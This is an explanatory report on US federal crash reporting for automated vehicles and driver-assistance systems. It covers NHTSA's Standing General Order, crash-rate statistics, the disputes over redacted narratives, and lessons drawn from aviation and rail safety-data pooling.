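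The time limit for reporting starts when the company has "notice", which means information from any source and in any form, including a lawsuit or a news story. The information doesn't have to be verified, so a rider's allegation can be enough.

The duty covers only companies that NHTSA has named and served with the order, which numbered 106 in May 2026. They include carmakers, software developers and fleet operators, but not private owners or dealers. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

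The company fills in a web form with details including the vehicle's make and identification number, the road conditions, what the vehicle was doing before the crash, what it hit, whether airbags deployed, and the worst injury anyone has alleged. It must also state whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain and write a narrative of the crash. If the company later learns something materially new about a five-day crash, it must send an update by the 15th of the following month.

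NHTSA publishes the reports every month as spreadsheets, which anyone can download from its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. NHTSA first removes personal information, including the day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle identification number. Companies can also ask it to withhold confidential business information, which the law shields from publication, but only in three fields: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was inside its domain, and the narrative. If a company properly claims a field as confidential, NHTSA withholds it until the agency's chief counsel rules on the claim.

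The main users of the crash reports are NHTSA's defect investigators, who look for patterns and then ask the company for detailed data. Journalists, insurers and rival developers can use the public version. State governments also get only the public version, because NHTSA is not allowed to give them the hidden fields.

### The 2025 amendment and the 2026 renewal

The current version of the order, which took effect on 16 June 2025, ended several requirements. Companies previously had to report the most serious crashes within one day. They also had to report any property damage involving an automated driving system, however small, and Level 2 crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed. Several companies could have to report the same crash, and companies with no crashes had to file a monthly form confirming it.

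Most of these cuts lose little useful information. A form confirming that nothing happened adds little, and NHTSA found that reports of minor bumps rarely led to any follow-up. Dropping the Level 2 tow-aways is harder to defend, since a car that can't be driven away has often been in a fairly serious crash. The amendment also makes it harder to compare report counts over time, because a fall after June 2025 could reflect the new thresholds. NHTSA keeps the older files in a separate archive.

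Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office to collect information like this. The last approval was for three years from March 2023, so NHTSA opened a docket for renewal in March 2026 and received 14 comments, four of them from one person. NHTSA answered them in a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), and left the order unchanged. It estimated that the order would take companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the previous approval.

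The order runs for three years from 24 April 2025, so it should last until April 2028. (Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, a law firm's briefing, gives an expiry date of April 2026, probably that of the previous version.) According to the briefing, NHTSA planned to propose a permanent rule in November 2025. Six months after that date, the renewal notice still described the rule as planned. Until a permanent rule is in place, the whole system depends on an order that NHTSA can rewrite fairly quickly, as it did in 2025.

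### Why counts mislead

NHTSA expects companies to report about 5,425 crashes a year involving automated driving systems and 3,704 involving Level 2 assistance. The United States has thousands of robotaxis and millions of cars with Level 2 systems, so robotaxis would have far more reported crashes per vehicle. That rate is a poor measure of their relative danger, because robotaxis drive all day, mostly in cities, and their operators learn of nearly every scrape and have to report many of them. A private car may use Level 2 assistance only on the motorway at weekends, and its maker may never hear about a crash.

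The first thing missing is the distance driven. Without it, a firm with a lower crash rate can look worse than one with a higher rate. If firm A's vehicles had 40 crashes in 20 million miles and firm B's had 10 in 2 million, A would report four times as many crashes, but its rate would be 2 per million miles and B's would be 5.

Small counts also leave a lot of room for luck. If crashes happen independently at a steady rate, 40 crashes in 20 million miles give a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 2.7 per million miles, and 10 in 2 million give about 2.4 to 9.2. The firms are unlikely to be equally safe, even though the two intervals overlap slightly. B drove one-eleventh of the combined miles, so with equal rates it should have had four or five of the 50 crashes, and it would have had 10 or more only about 1.3% of the time.

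Even so, B may be no worse at driving. Suppose both firms average 1 crash per million miles on freeways and 6 per million on city streets, but A drives mostly on freeways and B mostly in the city.

| | Freeway miles | Expected freeway crashes | City miles | Expected city crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 16 million | 16 | 4 million | 24 | 2 |
| Firm B | 0.4 million | 0.4 | 1.6 million | 9.6 | 5 |

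The firms are identical on each kind of road, so the whole difference comes from where they drive. Differences in weather, time of day and city can have the same effect.

Reporting thresholds also affect the comparison. If five of B's ten crashes were scrapes too minor for A to count, B's comparable rate would be 2.5 per million, and the remaining difference from A could easily be chance.

This problem regularly affects comparisons with human drivers, who often don't report minor crashes. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) compared the crash rate of Tesla's early robotaxis, roughly one per 57,000 miles, with three human benchmarks. The robotaxis' rate was about 3.5 times the human rate if people crash once every 200,000 miles, including unreported crashes; four times using Tesla's own figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles; and nearly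 nine times if people crash once every 500,000 miles.

The ratios also rest on very few crashes. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* lists 15 up to January 2026. With so few, the true crash rate could be between about 0.6 and 1.6 times the observed one, so the fourfold ratio could be as low as a little over two or as high as more than six. Even the low end looks worse than human drivers, even though Tesla had safety monitors in the cars.

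The latest figures on Tesla's Level 2 system are larger. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counted 950 crashes with airbag deployments in the first nine months of 2026. Of these, 414 were off the highway, up 186% from a year earlier, and 536 were on highways, up 160%. Airbag deployments are a fairly good measure because a connected car can report them automatically. Over roughly the same period, city driving rose from 36% to 42% of the system's miles, and the newsletter, which is critical of Tesla, links the rise in crashes to this shift. At the previous year's crash rates for each kind of road, however, the shift would have raised the total by only 1% or 2%. The rest must come from more miles, worse performance per mile or more complete reporting. The newsletter concludes that crashes grew faster than miles, but this relies on mileage figures that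 Tesla published voluntarily and in a form of its choosing.

Waymo's claim of 82% fewer injury-causing crashes likewise depends on mileage data that it releases voluntarily. Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to NHTSA in June about "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's safety figures. Such disputes are hard to settle while the companies hold the mileage data needed to calculate crash rates.

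Some commenters on the renewal therefore asked NHTSA to collect mileage, and it refused. It explained that the order is an "early-warning mechanism" for defects and that it can ask for mileage during an investigation. That is a fair description of the order's purpose, but the objection about the burden of reporting mileage is weaker. A robotaxi operator already knows how far its fleet has driven, and a quarterly total split by city and road type would take far less work than the two hours NHTSA allows for each crash report. The burden might be real for Level 2 systems, since some carmakers receive little data from their customers' cars.

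### Late, duplicate and missing reports

The order doesn't oblige a company to look for crashes, and a company can't report one it hasn't heard of. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, pointed NHTSA to two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford learned of the one in San Antonio after two weeks, from a social media post, and of the one in Philadelphia after a month, when the National Transportation Safety Board contacted the company. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that programme to send crash data.

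Both crashes happened in early 2024, when companies had one day to report a death. The day began only when Ford learned of a crash, so both reports could have been on time. Consumer Reports wants companies to be required to identify crashes whenever they are technically able to. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, saying the definition already covers information from any source. That doesn't address Ford's case, because Ford had no information until someone else supplied it. A carmaker with good data connections currently looks worse in the tables than one that hears about crashes only when customers complain.

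Duplicate reports are less of a problem than they were, but one crash can still produce an initial report, several updates and a report from a second company, so counting rows overstates the number of crashes. NHTSA adds an incident number to link these reports, but it can be wrong or missing when a company has mistyped a field such as the vehicle identification number. Some companies have also misclassified Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or automated driving systems as Level 2. A third file contains incidents for which the company did not report the type of system, and NHTSA leaves these out of its charts.

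Near misses are not included, because a crash requires an impact. Waymo's incursions near Burlingame, for example, would not appear in the tables. NHTSA declined to add near misses because of the extra burden, and this argument is stronger here than for mileage. An automated vehicle brakes for something every few minutes, and companies would need a common definition of which of those events count as near misses. A short list of clear events would be more practical, such as entering a closed road, blocking an emergency vehicle or standing still in a traffic lane for more than a few minutes.

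Companies file crash reports without any outside check. NHTSA rejected proposals for third-party verification, partly because it would delay the reports, but says it compares what companies file with police reports, news coverage and complaints. The best-known failure involved Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, which regulators learned about because there was video. The company later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and a further $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. Quick, unverified reports are probably still the right first step, but investigators should also routinely pull the logs for a sample of crashes.

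### The dispute over redactions

For almost a year, Tesla was the only operator of automated vehicles to withhold every crash narrative, while Waymo, Zoox and the others published detailed accounts. In May 2026 Tesla refiled its old reports with the narratives visible, and Electrek reviewed all 17.

In seven of the crashes, another vehicle ran into a Tesla that was stationary or creeping forward. In another, a car reversing the wrong way in a car park hit the Tesla, and in another a dog ran into the road. The remaining eight involved stationary objects, including a metal chain, a trailer hitch, an electricity pole and the side of a parked tow truck. Two of those eight happened after the software got stuck and a remote operator took over. One operator drove up a kerb into a fence at 8 mph, and the other drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the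 slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* also picked out the remote-driving crashes. Those crashes were probably the most useful part of the release, since anyone reading only the coded fields would have blamed the software.

Tesla makes its fullest argument for secrecy in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), a March letter about its answers to NHTSA's questions on eight reported incidents. It argues that publishing the answers would cause substantial competitive harm by revealing what its software can do, which data its cars capture and transmit, and how it investigates incidents. Rivals could learn something from such answers, and a company might write less candidly if it knew that competitors and claimants' lawyers would read them.

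The law is fairly favorable to this argument. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential if its owner customarily keeps it private, at least where the government has given an assurance of privacy. NHTSA drafted the order with that case in mind. The order states that NHTSA gives no such assurance for any field except the three, and that it intends to publish all the other fields.

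Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details are trade secrets, but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. Waymo's experience supports this, since it has published its crash narratives for years and is still the market leader. Tesla's secrecy kept useful information from the public and made its own robotaxis look worse than they were. In the Dallas pothole crash, for example, the record without the narrative would show only that a driverless Tesla had hit a fixed object and that someone had needed hospital care, which sounds like a car driving into a wall.

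The argument has since moved to driver assistance. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reported in September that Tesla had redacted why its cars were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged in two cases. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified further deaths and raised the same complaint about redacted records. A system that was engaged did not necessarily cause the crash, but without the narrative nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell whether it did.

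NHTSA could settle most of the dispute over confidentiality by splitting each crash narrative into a public part and a confidential part. The public part would describe what each vehicle and person did, at what speed, and who or what was in control. The confidential part would contain anything about the design of the software. Tesla's letter concerns software design, and its case for secrecy is much stronger there than for a description of a car reversing into a pole.

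### The proposed national repository

Congress has considered replacing the order with a National Automated Vehicle Safety Data Repository, but only for automated vehicles. The table compares the current order with the January draft of the SELF DRIVE Act, which is still a bill.

| | Standing General Order | Repository, January draft |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Automated driving and Level 2 | Automated driving only |
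| Who reports | Manufacturers and operators that NHTSA has named | All manufacturers of the systems or vehicles |
| Crashes | Serious crashes, plus many with only property damage | Serious crashes, plus any with a police report |
| Deadline | 5 days after notice, or the 15th of the next month | 20 days after the crash or 7 days after notice, whichever is later |
| Mileage | None | Quarterly, with paid service shown separately |
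| State access | Public version only | A process for timely access, with a duty of confidentiality |
| What companies may withhold | Three fields at most | Anything that meets the general rules on confidentiality |

The mileage reports would be the greatest improvement, though they would end after five years unless the Transportation Secretary extended them for two more. They would not separate miles by road type, so it would still be hard to compare a firm that drives mostly on freeways with one that drives mostly in cities. States could see information that NHTSA now has to keep from them, but in exchange they would lose the power to demand the same crash reports themselves.

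The order allows confidentiality claims for only three fields. The draft doesn't specify which fields qualify, so companies could try to withhold much more. Fleet operators that don't build their own vehicles or software would also have no duty to report. The manufacturer would report what it knew, which might be less than the operator knew.

The version that Latta introduced in February is weaker because it sets a longer deadline and covers fewer crashes. It leaves out the police-report crashes, so it covers almost exactly the crashes that companies now report within five days. NHTSA expects about 2,615 of the 5,425 automated-driving crashes each year to fall outside that group, so nearly half of the current reports would disappear from the national system. These crashes are less serious, but they include vehicles hitting poles, chains and kerbs without hurting anyone, which can reveal a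 software fault before it injures somebody. A company that learned of a death on the day it happened would have 30 days to report it, compared with five now.

### California and other countries

California collects much data that NHTSA doesn't. It has long required a report within 10 days of any collision that causes damage, injury or death, with no $1,000 threshold. Its quarterly data from passenger services also cover stops for remote assistance and miles driven without a rider. The permit rules it revised in April 2026 developed from a 2025 proposal to replace the annual count of disengagements, the moments when a test vehicle's software gives up control, with reports of system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. A separate state law lets police issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the company must pass it on to the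 Department of Motor Vehicles. NHTSA acknowledges that some state requirements duplicate its own and encourages states to align them, but it has no equivalent requirements for stalled cars or traffic offences.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act puts more weight on overall performance. The Transport Secretary must monitor how well authorised vehicles drive in general and publish a report every year. Regulations can require companies to collect and share information, and the police and local authorities to report incidents. It is a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. A company that did in Britain what Cruise did could therefore be prosecuted under the Act itself. The details depend on regulations that the government is still preparing. In December 2025 it opened a call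 for evidence on the framework, including what data companies should have to provide once their vehicles are in use.

The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to report safety-critical events to the authorities within about a month and to send a broader summary each year. These reports can cover events without a collision, such as a vehicle operating outside its design domain or failing to reach a minimal risk condition. A United Nations regulation on automated driving, which went forward for a vote in June 2026, has a similar reporting structure. The reports go to regulators, and neither set of rules creates a public table like NHTSA's. Type-approval files can also be closed, and Popa notes that the Dutch file on Tesla's driver assistance is sealed.

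China's 2021 national rules for road tests require a company to tell the local authorities within 24 hours about a crash that kills or seriously injures someone or wrecks a vehicle. Once the police have decided who was responsible, the company has five working days to send an analysis of the cause. In 2025 the industry ministry and the market regulator told carmakers to report crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving to them as well. A national standard now also requires new automated vehicles to carry a data recorder. Chinese regulators should therefore receive a quick notice, an explanation and the recorded data to check it against, which is more than NHTSA routinely asks for. Almost none of this reaches the public, so outsiders cannot test claims such as Robin Li's that robotaxis are ten times as safe as human drivers.

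## Pooled safety data and independent investigation: aviation, rail and road

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control as they approached Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn TWA's. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the agency's confidential reporting system to this accident.

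Robotaxi companies are in much the same position as that first airline. NHTSA requires them to file a report only if there is an impact, so a company whose car narrowly avoids one doesn't have to tell anybody. Aviation relies on near misses because it has few crashes to study. Airliners had 12 fatal accidents worldwide in 2025, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026).

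### Confidential reports to NASA

The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had good reason not to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and also accepts reports from controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else.

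The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how NASA handles safety reports. A pilot who has descended too early, for example, describes the event on a form with a strip for her name and contact details. NASA first checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes it on with her name attached. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the FAA. Otherwise, an analyst can contact her with questions and then deletes everything that might identify her or anyone else involved. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it without keeping a copy, so she holds the only proof that she filed the report.

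The FAA can't use her report, or anything derived from it, to take action against her. If it learns of the event in another way, such as from radar, it can still find that she broke a rule, but it will waive the fine or suspension if she meets certain conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. She must have filed the report within 10 days, and the FAA must not have found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

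NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 250 reports. NASA expected to receive about 126,000 aviation reports a year, according to its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing with the White House budget office. Airlines forward 85% of these reports from their own internal schemes. Processing costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report.

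NASA credits the reports with contributing to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight, and to the development of collision-avoidance systems. It accepts that nobody can count the accidents the reporting system has prevented. A rise in the number of reports could mean that pilots are making more mistakes or that they are more willing to admit them, so the number doesn't measure danger.

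### Pooled flight data

An airliner's recorders capture the whole flight, including events that the pilot did not notice and so could not report. In 2007 the FAA and the industry began combining such recordings in the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS). They worked with MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government. The FAA (2021) told Congress that the programme had faced considerable difficulties and started with only a few airlines. ASIAS now lists 45 commercial airlines, 161 general aviation and on-demand operators and 17 helicopter operators as members.

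Each airline downloads the data from its aircraft, removes the crews' identities and gives analysts access under a written agreement. The analysts combine these data with reports from pilots and controllers, air traffic records and weather. They might count how often aircraft approaching a particular runway receive a warning that they are too close to the ground. An airline with three such warnings might blame its crews, but if 20 airlines have warnings at the same place, the approach is probably at fault. An early study of this kind found a cluster of ground warnings over the hills around Oakland, California, and led to changes in how aircraft descended there.

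Airlines compete, so they needed assurances before taking part. Under the guiding principles in ASIAS's *Mission*, members may use the information only to address systemwide safety problems. An airline can compare its own record with the combined one, but it can't look up a rival's. FAA rules also largely prevent the agency from using recorded flight data to punish the airlines and pilots who supply it.

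### Investigation without blame

When an accident happens, Annex 13 to the international civil aviation treaty governs the investigation. The country where it happened normally leads. The countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft, and the one where its operator is based, can each send a representative. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and any proceedings to decide blame must be separate. Investigators should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and, where possible, a final one within 12 months. Anyone who receives a safety recommendation should reply within 90 days.

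Separating investigation from blame makes it easier for people to admit mistakes, although lawyers still argue over how far courts may use the findings. In the United States, the NTSB lets the airline and the manufacturer contribute engineers, because they know the aircraft best, but it excludes their lawyers and insurers and writes the conclusions itself.

Many countries don't complete their airline accident investigations. Investigators had released final reports for only about 58% of the accidents between 2020 and 2024, and 41% of the fatal ones, according to Flight Safety Foundation figures in Airways, an aviation magazine. All of those accidents had happened more than a year before the Foundation published its report.

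### The warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The helicopter was on a published route that passed beneath the approach to one runway. A helicopter flying over the eastern shoreline at the route's recommended maximum height would have been only about 75 feet below an airliner on that approach.

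The NTSB took almost exactly a year to agree on its conclusions, and *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* reports 74 findings and 50 recommendations. The NTSB determined that the probable cause included the FAA's failure to review its helicopter routes and the data it already had. NTSB chair Homendy (2026) gave Congress the details in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

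| Source of data | What it contained | What happened to it before the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports through their airlines | About 18 close calls a year between helicopters and airliners | Several bodies reviewed reports, mostly in isolation |
| Alarms from airliners' collision-avoidance systems | About 15 a month within 10 nautical miles | ASIAS had access to data from ground receivers but did not actively monitor them |
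| FAA risk-detection software | 390 encounters a month within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet of height | FAA staff checked mainly for broken rules |
| FAA radar records | 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet | The FAA did not use them to track close encounters |

The radar records show an average of about 67 encounters a year within 500 feet, nearly four times the number of close calls in the pilots' reports. The FAA's software also produced 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA staff classified none of them as a near collision, even though pilots and controllers reported close calls during that time.

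Those who could have acted often lacked the data. The Army did not belong to ASIAS and did not routinely monitor its helicopters' flight data. Price (2026) reported in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, that 49% of helicopters on the route exceeded its altitude limits at least once. The airline, PSA, did belong to ASIAS but couldn't see the radar-based data. Helicopter crews who set off an airliner's alarm often never found out. One helicopter operator changed its procedures when investigators told it about the alarms.

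Staff at the control tower had used incident reports to identify a hotspot where the aircraft later collided, and had proposed changes to the helicopter chart, but the FAA's air traffic organisation resisted. Collecting more data would probably not have helped, because nobody had defined how close was too close or made any office responsible for responding. Homendy set out a recommendation that the FAA define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them. Airlines might withhold their own recordings if the public could see them, but that is no reason to hide radar data, which the FAA collects itself.

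A national road authority could easily repeat this failure. Without a threshold for action, it could receive thousands of reports of robotaxis entering closed roads and still not act before a fatal crash.

### Close calls on the railways

NASA runs a similar scheme for American railroads, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), on behalf of the Federal Railroad Administration. Railroad workers can use it only if their employer has signed an agreement to take part. In its 2025 filing, NASA expected about 4,000 reports a year, compared with 126,000 from aviation.

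An early evaluation for the Federal Railroad Administration found that crews at one Union Pacific site moved about 31% more cars between incidents after the scheme began. This is encouraging, but the result comes from a single site, and other changes there may explain part of the improvement.

Most of the railroads that joined carry passengers. After a freight train carrying toxic chemicals derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, all the largest freight railroads promised to join. By the end of 2024 only two had started, Norfolk Southern with about 1,000 workers and BNSF with about 650. The freight railroads objected that workers could use a report to escape discipline for something the company already knew about. The concern is reasonable, but the FAA addresses it with the five-year condition, which stops a pilot from using the waiver repeatedly.

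In Britain, researchers at the University of Strathclyde started a confidential scheme called CIRAS for Scottish rail workers in 1996. It became national after a collision at Ladbroke Grove, in London, killed 31 people in 1999. CIRAS staff interview the worker, remove identifying details and send the concern to the company. The company has to answer, and CIRAS passes the answer back to the worker. ASRS doesn't promise individual responses. CIRAS serves only the staff of companies that belong to it. The published evidence consists mostly of counts of reports and replies, which show that people use the scheme but not that it prevents accidents.

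### What carmakers already share

The closest equivalent to ASIAS for American roads is the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which MITRE also operates. Carmakers join voluntarily, and NHTSA is the government partner. The PARTS study *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) lists staff from Ford, General Motors, Honda, Hyundai, Kia, Mazda, Mitsubishi, Stellantis and Subaru among its contributors, but nobody from Tesla or a robotaxi company.

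The carmakers tell MITRE which safety equipment each vehicle has, and MITRE matches this with police crash reports. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) covers 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. WardsAuto reported that automatic emergency braking reduced the rate of crashes into the vehicle ahead by 46% in 2015 to 2017 models and by 52% in 2021 to 2023 models. For rear-end crashes that caused injuries, the reduction was up to 60%, according to PARTS's *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury*.

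PARTS can estimate these effects without knowing how far each car was driven. Emergency braking should make a car hit others less often, but how often it is hit from behind should depend mainly on how much it is driven. If, for every 100 times they are hit from behind, cars without the system hit the vehicle ahead 100 times and cars with it hit the vehicle ahead 48 times, the system has prevented 52% of crashes into the vehicle ahead.

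The calculation would overstate the benefit if sudden automatic braking caused more cars to be hit from behind. PARTS (2025) tested this with pooled mileage data and found that cars with the system were hit from behind at the same rate or less often. The 52% figure is therefore unlikely to be too high for that reason, and may be slightly too low.

NHTSA's *PARTS* says the partnership will study automated driving "one day". Extending it to robotaxis would be harder than it sounds, because useful data would include their mistakes. Carmakers reveal very little by sharing which cars have emergency braking, since much of that is in the sales brochure and the published results describe the technology in general, not each company's version.

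### Independent investigators for automated vehicles

A thorough investigation can also reveal far more than a crash report. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict her path properly. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Other developers could check their own software for the same faults.

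The NTSB investigates only a small share of road crashes. It can also investigate events without a collision, and in January 2026 it began investigating Waymo vehicles that had driven past stopped school buses in Austin. If automated vehicles remain one subject among many for the NTSB, it will leave most such patterns to NHTSA. Companies have much more reason to be guarded with NHTSA because it can order a recall.

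Britain's Automated Vehicles Act gives this work to dedicated inspectors who investigate without assigning blame. They will be able to enter premises, examine vehicles and require people to provide information, so a company won't be able to withhold its logs by claiming commercial secrecy.

The new inspectors' weak point is their independence, because the minister who appoints them also authorises the vehicles. An inspector might have to conclude that the minister should never have approved one. The NTSB is outside the Transportation Department, which is partly why it could blame the FAA for the Washington collision. Britain's air and rail accident investigators work within the transport department and still criticise other public bodies, so the arrangement can succeed. But the new inspectors will need the same freedom to choose their cases and publish what they find.

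### Why companies keep their crash data

*My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews held in 2023 with 12 people from 12 organisations who worked on automated driving. Half worked in the traditional car industry and half in specialised automated-driving organisations. None reported using safety-critical data from outside their organisations to design their vehicles.

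The interviewees agreed sharing would be useful. One described the waste of so many companies driving around the San Francisco Bay Area to collect the same data. The interviewees also thought the usual obstacles were manageable. Companies already blur faces, for example, and have ways to reduce the volume of data. Sandhaus and colleagues conclude that privacy may be partly an excuse for not sharing.

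They identify two more basic barriers. First, crash data can reveal what the company that collected them considers dangerous, how it trains its software, where the software fails and who might be legally liable. Selecting the useful moments from a huge volume of driving is also expensive, and one interviewee's company had employed 600 to 700 people to label data. Second, the interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, and one said that "the data is the new gold."

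These answers are consistent, because every company would gain if all of them shared data, but each would gain even more by keeping its own and using everyone else's. Better software for exchanging files won't solve this incentive problem. Sandhaus and colleagues propose separating the safety knowledge that companies must share from the design knowledge they may keep, building common simulated tests, using universities as intermediaries and helping to pay for preparing data.

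The results can't show how common these attitudes are, because the study had only 12 interviewees, who were recruited through personal contacts and all gave a viewpoint described in the study as Western. Most were engineers and researchers. A company's lawyers, who often make the final decision on releasing data, might consider privacy and liability much more serious obstacles.

In *Mutual Benefit*, Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024) start from what companies owe the public. They compare road testing to medical research. A passenger in a test vehicle can consent to the risk, but a nearby pedestrian can't. They apply three principles from American research ethics. Respect for persons requires some substitute for individual consent, such as approval by a well-informed public authority. Beneficence requires companies not to expose people to a danger that another company has already discovered.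 Justice requires that those who bear the risk receive some of the benefit. They conclude that companies testing on public roads should have to share data through a trusted body, with more detail for crashes, near misses and moments when the software gives up control.

This is a strong argument for sharing information about hazards but a weaker one for publishing everything, because a rival's safety engineers can learn about a dangerous junction without the public seeing the raw recordings. It also applies less clearly to an established robotaxi service, which already gives the public something in return for the risk. But even an established service regularly tries out new software and new cities, so the argument still applies after a company starts charging fares.

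The two papers disagree mainly about whether to compel companies to share data. Goedicke and colleagues want a legal duty, while Sandhaus and colleagues put more weight on making companies willing to share. Aviation's experience supports voluntary reporting when the information exists only in a pilot's memory. But an automated vehicle records what it did, so an authority can order the company to hand over the logs.

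### What pooled miles can show

One reason to pool data is that deaths are rare. If deaths occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−λn). Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ requires this probability to be at most 5%, so *n* must be at least ln(20)/λ, or about 3/λ.

The current American rate is about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, so a company would need to drive about 272 million miles without a death. Researchers at RAND made the same calculation in 2016 and got 275 million. The required mileage rises quickly if anyone dies.

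| Deaths observed | Miles needed | Miles for each of ten firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million | 27 million |
| 1 | 431 million | 43 million |
| 2 | 572 million | 57 million |

Waymo has driven more than 300 million miles, which is above the first threshold, but it can't use that row because people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Waymo's car was not at fault, but the national rate includes every death regardless of fault. It also includes deaths on rural highways, where crashes are more often fatal. If the rate on the streets where robotaxis operate is half as high, a company needs twice as many miles.

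If ten firms pooled their miles, each would need only 27 million, less than Waymo drove in California alone in the third quarter of 2026. However, the result would apply only to the firms' average. A single firm with 27 million miles and no deaths has shown only that its rate is probably below 11 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the national rate.

A dangerous firm could easily go unnoticed in pooled data. If one firm's vehicles caused 5.5 deaths per 100 million miles, five times the national rate, they would still have a 22% chance of causing none in 27 million miles. If the other nine firms' rate was 0.2, the average would be 0.73. The ten firms could then correctly announce that together they were safer than human drivers, and the dangerous firm's passengers would not know the risk they faced. Software updates cause a similar problem within a single firm, because data from its early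 miles may be weak evidence of how safe its current version is.

PARTS can pool its data because emergency braking systems do much the same job in every car and it studies the technology as a whole. A regulator deciding whether to permit one company's robotaxis has to evaluate that company's system, so it needs separate mileage and crash data for each firm.

### Why pooled scenarios are more useful

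A description of a dangerous situation can help every firm, whatever software it uses. Goedicke and colleagues mention a Google car that came across a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom. Another company can run this scene in simulation with its own software if it has the layout of the street and the positions and speeds of the wheelchair and the duck. It doesn't need to know how Google's software responded. If the simulated car responds badly, the company has found a fault without putting anyone at risk.

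If there were 1,000 kinds of unusual scene, each occurring about once in 50 million miles, a firm that drove 10 million miles in a year would meet about 180 of those kinds. Ten such firms would together meet about 865. If they shared their records, each firm would learn of nearly five times as many kinds as it would alone, and a regulator could ask each firm how its current software handles them.

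Sharing a reconstructed scene also deals with much of the secrecy problem, because the scene can leave out the camera images, the labels and the car's own decisions. Sandhaus and colleagues favour shared virtual scenes partly for this reason. But a scene containing only positions and speeds won't reproduce a failure caused by low sun blinding a camera, so the description should also include the light and weather.

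Anonymity would be much harder to provide for robotaxi companies than for pilots. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies run robotaxis, and the city alone may identify the company. An intermediary could change the street names and delay publication, but rivals would often still guess which company was involved. The authority could more realistically promise not to use a submitted scene as grounds for a penalty, unless the company acted deliberately or hid a crash.

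Waymo would also contribute far more scenes than it received, because it drives far more than its American competitors. It might reasonably object to training their systems for free, so a voluntary pool could lose its most important member. A permit condition could instead require every operator to submit a scene after each serious near miss, and inspectors could check a sample against the vehicles' logs.

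Logs don't contain everything, though. A remote operator may know that she is supervising too many cars at once, or an engineer may know that a manager released an update before the tests were finished. Neither is likely to tell a regulator if they could lose their job for it. They would need a confidential channel like NASA's, run by a body that doesn't issue the permits.

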